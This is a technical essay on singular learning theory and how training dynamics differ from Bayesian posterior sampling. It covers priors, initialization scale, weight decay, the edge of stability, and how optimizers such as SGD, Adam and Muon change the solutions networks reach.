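These results are a serious problem for the claim that training resembles posterior sampling. The solutions that reliable, stable algorithms find make up a vanishing share of the posterior, which is a larger mismatch than a factor of ten or a shift in temperature. Comparing functions instead of parameters doesn't remove the mismatch, because two different settings of an odd number of binary weights always compute different functions.

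A defender of free energy can reply that the theory compares regions of weight space rather than single points. If the regions are of equal size, the one with the lowest free energy contains the most solutions. In the made-up example, the region around the cluster has $2^{0.2N}$ times the posterior probability of a region containing one isolated solution. The isolated solutions have more posterior probability in total only because there are $2^{0.5N}$ such regions. An algorithm that seeks the region with the lowest free energy would therefore find the cluster. On this view, the free energy is sound, and the mistake is to expect algorithms to weight each solution equally.

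The reply is correct, but it defends only the weaker claim that training finds regions of low free energy, and that claim depends on a region size that the posterior doesn't specify. If the regions are very large, typical solutions fill most of every region and the dense clusters no longer stand out. Nobody has derived the right size, or the right value of $y$, from the way an algorithm moves. The best argument for this approach is its successful predictions, such as the test error of one heuristic and the point at which replicated SGD stops working.

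Ordinary SGD is a poor example of the weaker claim in these models. In the two-layer network, SGD failed at densities where dense regions still existed. The most direct version of SGD for the binary perceptron can't fit random patterns, although simple modifications of it can. A region's low free energy doesn't guarantee that SGD will reach it.

The choice of likelihood may partly explain why typical posterior draws differ from the solutions algorithms find. A likelihood of zero or one, as in guess-and-check, doesn't favor solutions with a larger margin. If the posterior accepted only solutions whose weighted sums all clear zero by a fixed margin, a typical draw would look much more like what algorithms find, because Abbe, Li and Sly proved that almost all such solutions lie in large clusters of ordinary solutions. But the draw would still be isolated among the solutions with that margin,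 so a stable algorithm couldn't reliably find it as a solution to the problem that requires the margin.

### A fixed model or a growing one

Singular learning theory doesn't directly cover the binary perceptron. With discrete weights, the volume of nearly optimal parameters stops shrinking once only the best settings remain, so $\lambda = 0$ and the free energy has no $\log n$ term. In the theory, the model also stays fixed while the number of examples $n$ grows, whereas in the perceptron results the number of weights grows in proportion to the data. If the perceptron's size is fixed and a teacher labels the examples, the teacher is the only solution left beyond about 1.25 examples per weight. The choice between dense and isolated solutions therefore disappears well before the large-$n$ limit that the theory describes.

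Practical networks are often far from that limit, though. The MNIST network for which Lau and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ has 1.9 million weights, so its 60,000 training images give about 0.03 examples per weight. In that range the number of regions can matter more than the learning coefficient. Suppose a network with $N$ weights has $e^{0.001N}$ regions with a high $\lambda$ for every equally accurate region with a low one. With 1.9 million weights, this adds 1,900 to the log odds of a high $\lambda$. At 60,000 examples $\log n$ is about 11, so the two values of $\lambda$ would have to differ by more than 170 for the posterior to favor the low one. The free-energy formula for a fixed model puts the number of regions into its constant term, which becomes negligible as $n$ goes to infinity. But in a large network with limited data, the posterior could favor the less degenerate solutions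 because there are so many more of them, even if every estimate of $\lambda$ is right.

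## What plays the role of the prior?

In singular learning theory, a smooth, positive prior affects only the constant term of the free energy, so with enough data the choice of prior should hardly matter. SGD has no explicit prior. The nearest equivalents are its random starting weights, weight decay, the length of training and the network's architecture, and some of these affect the outcome no matter how much data there is.

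### A term that doesn't grow with the data

A smooth, positive prior density changes $V(\varepsilon)$ by at most a constant factor, so $\lambda$ and $m$ stay the same. The free energy shifts by a bounded amount, roughly $-\log\varphi(w^*)$ for a solution $w^*$. Under a Gaussian prior with variance $s^2$, the free energies of two solutions therefore differ by an extra

$$\frac{\|w_\beta^*\|^2 - \|w_\alpha^*\|^2}{2s^2}.$$

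In the toy model of superposition, this term is the 2.75 that Chen and colleagues added for the 6-gon. For another transition, from a variant of the 4-gon to the 5-gon, they found that including the prior moves the predicted crossover from 327 examples to 380. A narrower prior has a larger effect. Halving its standard deviation would raise 2.75 to 11 and move their predicted crossover between the 5-gon and the 6-gon from 601 examples to about 1,040.

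In a large network the constant can be very large. If the squared norms of two solutions differ by 1,000, a prior with variance 1 changes their relative free energy by 500, which is slightly more than the change from the 10,000 sharper directions in the earlier example.

The prior can also change $\lambda$ itself, but only if its density fails the theorems' requirement that it be positive and smooth. For the loss $w^2$, a density proportional to $w^2$ near zero gives the region $w^2 \le \varepsilon$ a probability of order $\varepsilon^{3/2}$, which raises $\lambda$ from $1/2$ to $3/2$. This is why *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) defines the coefficient for a model, a true distribution and a prior together.

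### Starting weights as draws from a prior

In linear models the random starting point can stand in for the prior exactly. Suppose a model with two weights has to satisfy $w_1 + w_2 = 2$, and both weights start as independent standard normal draws. The gradient of the squared error always points along $(1,1)$, so gradient descent changes the sum and leaves the difference $\delta = w_1 - w_2$ alone. It ends at

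$$\Bigl(1 + \frac{\delta}{2},\; 1 - \frac{\delta}{2}\Bigr), \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 2).$$

For example, gradient descent started at $(0.5, -0.3)$ ends at $(1.4, 0.6)$. A Bayesian with the same standard normal prior would condition on $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. The sum and difference of two independent standard normals are independent, so conditioning on the sum also leaves $\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,2)$. Each run of gradient descent therefore ends at an exact sample from the posterior for noiseless data.

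The same holds for any linear model with outputs $\Phi w$, where $\Phi$ has one row per training example. If the rows are independent, gradient descent from $w_0$ ends at

$$w_\infty = w_0 + \Phi^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top)^{-1}(y - \Phi w_0),$$

which has the posterior's mean and covariance when $w_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$. Matthews, Hron and colleagues presented this method, "sample-then-optimize", at the 2017 workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*. All the randomness comes from the starting point. Using batches makes no difference, because every batch gradient is a combination of the rows of $\Phi$, and only one exact fit is reachable from $w_0$ along those directions.

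If the labels are noisy, sampling the posterior requires adding fresh noise to the targets for each run and a penalty that pulls the weights toward that run's starting point. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) uses a method like this to draw posterior samples with SGD. Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights toward zero instead, so in the example it would bring every run to nearly the same point, close to $(1,1)$.

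The match also requires the starting variances to be proportional to the learning rates. If $w_1$ starts with variance 4 and $w_2$ with variance 1, the posterior for $w_1$ has mean 1.6 and variance 0.8, but gradient descent gives mean 1 and variance 1.25. Giving $w_1$ four times the learning rate of $w_2$ would restore the match.

### Infinitely wide networks

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, showed that with small enough learning rates, very wide networks behave like linear models throughout training. Each weight moves so little that a first-order expansion around the starting weights remains accurate. Two covariance functions, or kernels, then describe a run. The first, $K$, is the covariance of the outputs at random starting weights, the same one that Mingard and colleagues used for their Gaussian process. The second is the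 neural tangent kernel $\Theta$, which describes how a training step on one input changes the output on another:

$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_w f(x)\cdot\nabla_w f(x').$$

If only the last layer trains, the two kernels are equal, and with squared-error loss the trained network is an exact posterior sample. If all the layers train, the average trained output on test inputs is $\Theta_*\Theta^{-1}y$, while the Bayesian average is $K_*K^{-1}y$. Lee and colleagues found that networks trained this way don't follow the posterior of any probabilistic model, except when the kernels are proportional, as in a network with no nonlinearity and no bias terms. The problem, as in the example with unequal variances, is that the initial randomness doesn't match the rates at which training changes the outputs.

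He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, traced the mismatch to the earlier layers, which add to $\Theta$ but not to the initial variance. They supplied the missing variance by adding a fixed random function with covariance $\Theta - K$ to each network. In the infinite-width limit, each trained network is then a sample from the posterior for a prior with covariance $\Theta$. Ordinary training is close to Bayesian inference in this limit, but gradient noise is not the reason. The learning coefficient can't explain the outcome either, because in a linear model $\lambda$ is the same at every solution.

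### The scale of the starting weights

Networks of ordinary width can leave this linear regime, and the size of the starting weights helps determine whether they do. For example, the network $abx$ has a tangent kernel proportional to $a^2+b^2$. Suppose it learns the function $x$ by gradient descent with very small steps. If $(a,b)$ starts at $(10,0)$, it ends near $(10,0.1)$ and the kernel grows by only 0.02 percent, so the network is in the lazy regime. If $(a,b)$ starts at $(0.1,0)$, it ends near $(1,1)$ and the kernel grows 200-fold because both layers have to change, which is called feature learning.

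Both runs learn the same function, but in models with more inputs the scale also affects which function training finds. Take the linear model from the work of Li and colleagues, whose coefficients have the form $c_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2$, and start every weight at $\alpha$. Noiseless gradient descent on a single example with inputs $x_i$ gives

$$c_i = 2\alpha^2\sinh(x_i s),$$

where $s$ is a number that grows until the model fits the example. If the inputs are 2 and 1 and the target is 2, a large $\alpha$ leads to about $(0.8, 0.4)$, the solution with the smallest sum of squares. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the result is about $(0.995, 0.010)$, which nearly ignores the second input.

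In high dimensions, this difference is too large to treat as a constant correction. Training from a small start approximately minimizes the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is a standard method for finding sparse solutions. If only 5 of 10,000 features matter, that method needs on the order of 50 examples, compared with 10,000 for a large start. Peleg and Hein gave SGD smaller starting weights and found that the scale can matter in real networks too.

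More data doesn't necessarily remove the influence of the starting point. For the earlier loss $a^2b^4$, a run ends on the more degenerate line, $b=0$, if $b^2 < 2a^2$ at the start. With standard normal starting weights, 61 percent of runs do. If the starting values of $b$ are three times as spread out, only 28 percent do. These shares come from the average loss on unlimited data, so more examples wouldn't change them. The same change to a Bayesian's prior would multiply the odds of $b=0$ over $a=0$ by a constant, but those odds would still grow as $n^{1/4}$ with the number of examples $n$.

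### Weight decay

Adding a penalty $\frac{g}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the average loss multiplies the likelihood by $e^{-ng\|w\|^2/2}$. This is a Gaussian prior with variance

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{ng}.$$

With $g = 0.0005$, the prior's variance is 0.04 for 50,000 examples and 0.002 for a million. But the free-energy theorem assumes a prior that doesn't change with $n$. To keep the variance at 1, an engineer would have to set $g$ to $1/n$, which is 0.00002 for 50,000 examples.

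If $g$ stays fixed, the penalty grows as fast as the log-likelihood, so the theory must include it in the loss. The penalty can remove degeneracy. When the little network learns $x$ without the penalty, the minima form the curve $ab=1$, and $\lambda = 1/2$. With the penalty, only two minima remain, near $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The penalized loss curves upward in both directions at each, so $\lambda = 1$, the regular value for two parameters. In larger networks, weight decay also breaks the rescaling symmetry between layers, but it preserves any symmetry that leaves the norm unchanged, such as the rotations in the toy model of superposition.

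Larsson's theorem about Langevin dynamics avoids this problem by keeping the decay term fixed while $\beta$, which multiplies the gradient of the loss, grows. In ordinary training, the decay term has a fixed strength relative to that gradient, so $\beta$ would multiply it too.

The prior that weight decay represents also depends on the noise. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) derives a prior variance of $T/g$ for Langevin dynamics at temperature $T$. In the earlier numerical example, with learning rate 0.1 and batches of 100, the isotropic approximation gave SGD a temperature of 0.0005. At $g = 0.0005$ the prior variance is therefore 1, not the 0.04 that applies when the penalized loss is used to find the peak of the ordinary posterior. The variance at a fixed learning rate and batch size also doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, because SGD's temperature then doesn't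 depend on $n$.

### The length of a run

Stopping early has an effect similar to weight decay, except that the pull is toward the starting point. On a quadratic loss, $k$ steps of gradient descent cover a fraction $1-e^{-\eta hk}$ of the distance to the minimum in a direction of curvature $h$. With a penalty of strength $g$ centered on the starting point, the best solution covers a fraction $h/(h+g)$. The two roughly agree if $g = 1/(\eta k)$:

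| $\eta hk$ | Distance covered by early stopping | Distance covered with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 9% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 75% |

The corresponding prior variance is $\eta k/n$. If training lasts $E$ epochs, then $k = En/B$ and the variance is $\eta E/B$, which doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. A fixed number of epochs is therefore closer to the theory's fixed prior than a fixed weight decay is. But early stopping matches the posterior's average better than its spread. If the starting weights have this prior's variance, then where $\eta hk = 1$ the posterior variance is 50 percent of the prior variance, while the variance across stopped runs is only 14 percent of it.

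*Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar effect of training time in Langevin dynamics without weight decay. A valley such as $ab=1$ extends to infinity, so the weights never reach equilibrium. Along a perfectly flat direction, a random walk at temperature $T$ has variance $2Tt$ after time $t$, the same as an equilibrium distribution under a penalty of strength $1/(2t)$. The paper proves that this equilibrium approximation becomes accurate at long times for diagonal networks, in which each coefficient is a product of its own separate weights, provided the loss is convex in the coefficients and grows without bound. In simulations of linear networks with full weight matrices, the weights also behaved as if under this penalty, which weakens over time, and the distribution shifted toward matrices with small singular values.

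In ReLU networks, weakening the penalty can have a destructive effect that Portilheiro and colleagues call heat death. A ReLU network is dead, meaning it outputs zero for every input, if all the units in one layer are inactive. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change this, so in a bias-free network with at least two hidden layers, dead networks take up the same share of weight space at every scale. The share taken up by working solutions shrinks as the weights grow, because most large weights produce outputs that are far too large. Portilheiro and colleagues prove that as the penalty goes to zero at a fixed temperature, the equilibrium probability of the zero function goes to one. When they trained small ReLU networks without a penalty, the networks moved toward the zero function over time even though their loss increased.

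Heat death shows that a prior's constant term can outweigh the data if the prior is wide enough. In a network with 1,000 weights, making a Gaussian prior ten times as wide multiplies the volume of dead networks by $10^{1000}$, measured relative to the prior density at zero. In the equal-width networks that Portilheiro and colleagues analyze, the volume of working solutions grows only logarithmically with the prior's width. If the working solutions' average loss is 0.1 lower than the dead networks', offsetting the tenfold widening takes about 23,000 more examples, ignoring the logarithms. Singular learning theory excludes the limit of an infinitely wide prior by assuming a bounded parameter set. Portilheiro and colleagues don't extend their results to SGD, whose noise tends to pull the weights toward particular parts of regions of similar loss instead of spreading them out.

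### Architecture and Skalse's criticism

Even a featureless prior over weights can strongly favor some functions, because a network's architecture maps far more parameter settings to some functions than to others. The counts of functions produced by random weights showed this. In *my criticism of singular learning theory*, Skalse argues that this map and the prior together determine how a Bayesian learner generalizes, and that singular learning theory abstracts away from both.

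Skalse's main example is a polynomial model with 15 parameters:

$$f(x) = \theta_1 + \theta_2\theta_3x + \theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2 + \theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x^3 + \theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}x^4.$$

Skalse considers a model that has to fit the single point $(1,1)$. He argues that it would be more likely to fit the point with a complicated function such as $x^4$ than with a constant, because more directions in parameter space leave $x^4$ unchanged. A model could therefore satisfy the theory's assumptions and still generalize badly.

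The example doesn't work as stated. With one data point, the loss depends only on $f(1)$, which always changes at the same rate with $\theta_1$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ at every solution. With enough data to determine the whole polynomial, each of the five coefficients adds $1/2$, whether its true value is zero or not, so $\lambda = 5/2$ for both functions. The multiplicity is 11 for the constant $f(x)=1$ and 7 for $x^4$, which slightly favors the constant. In a 2023 reply, Murfet was unsure which function had the lower coefficient but agreed that someone could build a model with the property Skalse wanted. Lau and colleagues' lookup-table model shows that Skalse's general point is correct.

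Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that the theory doesn't ignore the map, since $\lambda$ depends on it. He is right, but the free-energy theorem holds for any map that meets its conditions. The theorem gives the consequences of a small $\lambda$ but doesn't determine which functions have one. Skalse has the stronger case on the prior, because all smooth positive priors give the same $\lambda$.

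Murfet separated two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than examples can generalize at all. Murfet thought the theory came close to answering this, subject to doubts about the large-sample limit, the finite-variance condition and the step from Bayesian error to the test error of SGD. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data. Murfet conceded that the theory was far from answering this, since it doesn't identify what distinguishes networks from other singular models, and that some introductory posts had led readers to think otherwise.

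Murfet still held that the theory makes the second question more precise, by turning it into the question of why networks have a low $\lambda$ on natural data. Skalse agreed that this step is relevant and nontrivial, and that a low $\lambda$ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but thought studying the map directly was more promising. Skalse also pointed out that generalization is only puzzling when data is scarce relative to what the model can express. This objection still stands, because when data is scarce the prior's constant term can matter as much as $\lambda\log n$.

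Skalse's own explanation is that the map gives simple functions exponentially more parameter settings, and that SGD behaves roughly like uniform sampling from the settings that fit the data. The second claim is at least as strong as any assumption about SGD that singular learning theory needs, and Peleg and Hein's results, discussed earlier, count against it.

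## Do the edge of stability and the choice of optimizer show that dynamics dominate?

The edge of stability is strong evidence that training dynamics determine how sharp a network's solution is. It is weaker evidence about the learning coefficient $\lambda$, because two solutions can differ greatly in sharpness and still have the same $\lambda$. Different optimizers also reach different solutions to the same problem, but few experiments compare them at equal training loss.

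### A posterior has no learning rate

The critics' best argument is that a posterior depends only on the data, the model and the prior, none of which includes a learning rate. So if changing the learning rate changes some property of the trained network, the training dynamics must affect that property. For SGD, a defender can answer that the learning rate sets the temperature. But full-batch gradient descent has no gradient noise, so its temperature is zero at every learning rate.

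When the little network learns the function $x$, its solutions form the curve $ab=1$, and gradient descent can settle only where $a^2+b^2$ is below $1/\eta$. With a uniform prior on weights between $-100$ and $100$, the posterior spreads evenly over $\log |a|$ along the curve. At $\eta = 0.1$, about 75 percent of the posterior lies where gradient descent can't settle, and at $\eta = 0.01$ about 50 percent does. More data wouldn't change these percentages, because $\lambda$ is the same everywhere on the curve.

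### The edge of stability

On the quadratic loss $\frac{1}{2}hx^2$, each step of gradient descent multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta h$. If the curvature $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$, this factor is below $-1$, so $x$ changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. For a learning rate of $\eta = 0.01$, the threshold is 200. At a curvature of 210, the factor is $-1.1$, and the magnitude of $x$ grows about 14,000-fold in 100 steps.

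Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that networks can keep training after their sharpness reaches this threshold. They used full-batch gradient descent to train a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The sharpness rose steadily, a tendency they call progressive sharpening, until it reached the threshold of 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. The loss then continued to fall unevenly while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200, where one would expect training to diverge. They saw the same pattern across many architectures and tasks.

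Several experiments show that the learning rate sets this limit. When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues cut the rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped at the new threshold of 300. With standard momentum $\mu$, the sharpness levelled off at $(2+2\mu)/\eta$, the threshold for a quadratic. In a VGG network trained with near-infinitesimal steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Gradient descent can therefore reach sharp regions, but ordinary learning rates keep it out of them. Steps small enough to avoid the threshold would make training on CIFAR-10 unreasonably slow.

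Not every network reaches the edge of stability. Progressive sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and with cross-entropy loss the sharpness usually drops at the end of training. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that progressive sharpening happens only if sharpness would stabilize above its starting value and the effective learning rate leaves room for it to rise. In simple models such as matrix factorization, training often ends well below $2/\eta$. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, had to construct a special function to prove that gradient descent can finish close to this threshold.

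### Why training doesn't diverge

Damian, Nichani and Lee explained the recovery in 2023 by expanding the loss to third order. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, give a shorter version of the argument. Let $\bar w$ be the average position of the weights, $S$ the sharpness there, $u$ the sharpest direction, and $x$ the current displacement along $u$. The gradient at the displaced point is

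$$\nabla L(\bar w + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar w) + xS\,u + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w).$$

The middle term drives the oscillation, but its effect averages out because $x$ keeps changing sign. The last term depends on $x^2$, so its effect doesn't average out, and it moves the weights toward lower sharpness at each step. This effect strengthens as the oscillation grows, until the sharpness falls below $2/\eta$. The oscillation then dies down and progressive sharpening resumes.

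Averaging over the oscillation gives a smooth path, the central flow:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\Bigl[\nabla L + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla S\Bigr].$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the average of $x^2$. To find it, Cohen, Damian and colleagues use the observation that the sharpness stays at $2/\eta$. Along this path the sharpness changes at the rate $\eta\langle\nabla S, -\nabla L\rangle - \frac{1}{2}\eta\sigma^2\|\nabla S\|^2$, and setting the rate to zero gives

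$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\langle \nabla S, -\nabla L\rangle}{\|\nabla S\|^2}.$$

Substituting this value removes exactly the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness. Gradient descent at the edge therefore behaves like a constrained optimizer that lowers the loss while keeping $S \le 2/\eta$. A more general version of this analysis allows several directions to reach the threshold at once.

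In a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, the weights stayed close to the central flow but moved far from the path of gradient descent with infinitesimal steps. The formula also predicted the size of the oscillations. The derivation of the central flow is heuristic, though *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) later derived it as a formal limit of gradient descent. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) confirms the approximation on three other networks. It also reports that training that left the central flow and continued with infinitesimal steps produced a tangent kernel less aligned with the labels, so the learning rate can influence which features a network learns as well as the sharpness.

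A posterior also penalizes sharpness, through the term $\frac{1}{2n}\log S$ in its free energy per training example. With 5,000 examples and a sharpness of 200, one more unit of sharpness adds only 0.0000005 to that free energy, and the increase shrinks as the dataset grows. This penalty has no threshold at 200. In the central flow, by contrast, the penalty's strength $\frac{1}{2}\sigma^2$ takes whatever value holds the sharpness at the threshold.

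### Sharpness under SGD

With small batches, the sharpness of the full training loss usually settles below $2/\eta$. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a different quantity that settles at the threshold. They call it Batch Sharpness:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\,g_b^\top H_b\, g_b\,]}{\mathbb{E}\,[\,\|g_b\|^2\,]},$$

where $g_b$ and $H_b$ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on one batch. It measures how curved each batch's loss is along the step that SGD takes on that batch. In three kinds of image classifier, it rose to $2/\eta$ and stayed there regardless of batch size.

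They also changed the settings during training. Raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch made the loss spike, even when the full-batch sharpness was below both the old and the new threshold. Cutting the learning rate let the sharpness rise again, but not as high as in a run that used the smaller rate from the start, so the final sharpness depended on the run's history. A sampler's long-run distribution depends only on its current settings, so these runs either had no such distribution or were far from reaching it.

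Andreyev and Beneventano added several kinds of noise to full-batch gradient descent and compared the results with SGD at a batch size of 16. Isotropic noise, and noise applied independently to each weight, did not hold the sharpness well below $2/\eta$, but randomly reweighting the training examples did. This bears on the Langevin picture because reweighting changes the curvature from step to step as well as the gradient, whereas Langevin dynamics perturbs only the gradient.

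Schmid and Murray derive how such changes in curvature lower the threshold. Suppose the curvature of single-example losses along the sharpest direction has mean $h$ and variance $\kappa h^2$. Apart from a small correction, the variance of the weights across runs then grows without limit once $h$ exceeds

$$\frac{2}{\eta\,(1+\kappa/B)}.$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, $\kappa = 10$ and batches of 50, the threshold falls from 200 to 167. Typical runs can remain bounded somewhat above this threshold, because a few extreme runs account for most of the variance.

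Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, propose a different mechanism, which needs only gradient noise. Let $\alpha = -\langle\nabla L,\nabla S\rangle$ measure progressive sharpening, let $\beta$ be the squared length of the part of $\nabla S$ perpendicular to $u$, and let $\sigma_u^2$ be the noise variance along $u$. To cancel progressive sharpening, the oscillation must have an average $x^2$ of $2\alpha/\beta$. Noise adds $\eta^2\sigma_u^2$ to $x^2$ at each step. If the sharpness is $\Delta$ below $2/\eta$, each step also shrinks $x^2$ by a fraction of about $2\eta\Delta$. The two effects balance when

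$$\Delta = \frac{\eta\,\beta\,\sigma_u^2}{4\alpha}.$$

Liao and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01, so the threshold was 200. In a fully connected network, the sharpness settled at 207.8 with full-batch training, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, it fell from 202 with full batches to 131 with batches of 50. The formula implies that the gap below the full-batch sharpness should shrink 20-fold between batches of 50 and 1,000, and in the fully connected network it shrank about 40-fold. Because $\alpha$ is hard to measure, they rescaled the prediction to match the data at one batch size, so the experiments test how the gap varies with batch size but not how large it should be.

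Andreyev and Beneventano found no consistent power law relating the gap to batch size. Their result may differ from Liao and colleagues' partly because they measured the gap from $2/\eta$, while Liao and colleagues measured it from the full-batch result. The failure of artificial noise also suggests that gradient noise isn't the whole explanation. It doesn't rule the mechanism out, because noise applied independently to each weight may be much weaker along the sharpest direction than SGD's own noise.

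### Different optimizers on the same problem

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that engineers should choose an optimizer partly for the kind of solution it finds, as they already do with architectures. Some of the clearest evidence comes from problems with many exact solutions. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, compared nine optimizers on recovering a matrix $W = UV^\top$ from too few measurements. Rotating $U$ and $V$ together leaves $W$ and the loss unchanged. Gradient descent respects this symmetry, and from small starting weights it tends to find low-rank solutions. Adam scales the step for each weight separately, so its result depends on the choice of coordinate axes, and it lacks the low-rank bias. On four hyperspectral images, the distance between Adam's solution and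 gradient descent's was hundreds to thousands of times the distance between two gradient-descent runs with different step sizes. A posterior with a Gaussian prior has the same rotational symmetry as the loss, so it can't explain a result that depends on the axes.

With label noise, SGD drifts toward a smaller sum of curvatures, as described earlier. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, prove that Adam instead drifts toward a smaller sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries. Suppose the Hessian is diagonal, with entries 4 and 4 at one solution and 9 and 0 at another. SGD drifts toward the first, where the sum is 8 rather than 9, and Adam toward the second, where the sum of square roots is 3 rather than 4. If the zero entry marks a perfectly flat direction, the second solution has the smaller $\lambda$, $1/2$ against 1, so the posterior gives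 it more weight. Neither optimizer computes a posterior, but in this example Adam drifts toward the solution with more posterior weight and SGD doesn't.

Comparisons on ordinary networks are harder to interpret. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) reports that Adam reaches much sharper solutions than gradient descent with momentum when the two train equally fast. However, both reach sharper solutions at smaller learning rates, so momentum at a low rate can reach a sharper solution than Adam at a high one.

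Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, included Muon, a newer optimizer that makes the update to each weight matrix about equally strong in all its independent directions. They tuned each optimizer separately and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 16 epochs. They measured adaptive sharpness, a version that doesn't change when the weights are rescaled without affecting the loss:

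| Optimizer | Fixed learning rate | Decaying learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 2.06 | 0.32 |
| Adam | 1.93 | 0.56 |
| Muon | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Muon found the flattest solutions with a fixed learning rate and the sharpest with a decaying one, so the schedule mattered as much as the optimizer. The runs also weren't compared at the same loss. With a fixed rate, SGD reached only 80 percent accuracy on validation images. Its training accuracy was at most 8 points higher, or about 88 percent, compared with at least 94 percent for one version of Muon. Some of the difference in sharpness could reflect how far training had progressed with each optimizer.

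In separate full-batch runs, Čović and colleagues adjusted the curvature for each optimizer's step sizes and found that Muon stayed stable well above the threshold that limits Adam. They suspect that Muon's updates line up poorly with the sharpest directions, but they didn't test this. If they are right, each optimizer needs its own stability rule.

*Same Error, Different Function* (2026) comes closer to a matched comparison. On financial time series, where little of the signal is predictable, the optimizer influenced which function a network learned even when test losses were statistically indistinguishable. This is good evidence that training dynamics matter, since the networks differed in their behavior and not only in their weights.

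No one seems to have compared the LLC across SGD, Adam, Muon and sharpness-aware minimization, an optimizer designed to seek flat solutions. The closest results are the earlier ResNet18 runs by Lau and colleagues, which varied the settings of SGD. Penalizing large weights also lowered the LLC estimates in those runs.

### Does sharpness matter to the theory?

A defender of the Bayesian theory can reply that sharpness affects only the constant term of the free energy. The effect is small for a single direction. The drop from 202 to 131 in the convolutional network changes the free energy by about 0.2, and the rise from 6.3 to 2,227.6 in the VGG network changes it by about 3. By comparison, a difference of $1/2$ in $\lambda$ changes it by about 4 at 5,000 examples. The total effect of sharpness could be much larger if thousands of other directions became sharper too.

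But a term that barely affects the posterior can still determine where training ends. Suppose one solution has a single curved direction with curvature 300, so $\lambda = 1/2$, and another has two curved directions with curvature 50 each, so $\lambda = 1$. The posterior favors the first at any reasonable sample size. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 can't settle at the first solution, because 300 is above the threshold of 200. Lowering the learning rate to 0.005 raises the threshold to 400, so gradient descent can settle there.

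If high learning rates often exclude sharp solutions with a small $\lambda$, the LLC should rise with the learning rate. In ResNet18, the estimated LLC fell instead, which suggests that high learning rates don't often exclude such solutions there, unless the fall came from flattening alone.

### The optimizer as a temperature

If the learning rate only sets a temperature, runs with the same ratio of learning rate to batch size should end in similar places. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) found that test accuracy stayed the same at a constant ratio, as long as batches weren't too large. But the paper's theory also includes a penalty on the full-batch gradient that depends on the learning rate alone.

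Sharpness counts against the temperature account more directly. Liao and colleagues trained a convolutional network with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 50, and its sharpness settled at 131. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size would leave the temperature unchanged but lower the stability threshold to 100, so the sharpness should settle near or below 100.

Full-batch training removes the temperature. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradients reached 95.67 percent accuracy, as good as highly tuned SGD. Random changes to the images still added some noise in that run. Without any randomness in the images or the steps, full-batch training matched tuned SGD, and it exceeded 95 percent when trained on a fixed dataset enlarged tenfold. Full-batch training took far longer to run than SGD.

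This result weakens explanations that attribute good generalization mainly to noise, including the critics' view that noise collapses neurons or pushes SGD toward flat regions and the defenders' view that noise makes SGD sample a posterior. It doesn't count against the volume hypothesis, because large regions could still attract more of the random starting points. The learning rate itself could also still affect generalization, since gradient descent reaches the edge of stability without noise. However, equal accuracy doesn't show that the two methods find the same solutions.

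### Restricting the posterior

A more promising reply is that the learning rate restricts the region that training can reach, and a posterior describes what happens inside it. The central flow supports the first half, because it follows the gradient within the region where $S \le 2/\eta$. The second half can be tested on the little network with the uniform prior and $\eta = 0.1$, where the restricted posterior spreads evenly over $\log |a|$ for $|a|$ between about 0.32 and 3.1. Gradient descent from small positive starting weights instead ends close to $(1,1)$ every time. The dependence on history is also a problem, because two runs that finish with the same learning rate would have the same restricted posterior but can end with different sharpness.

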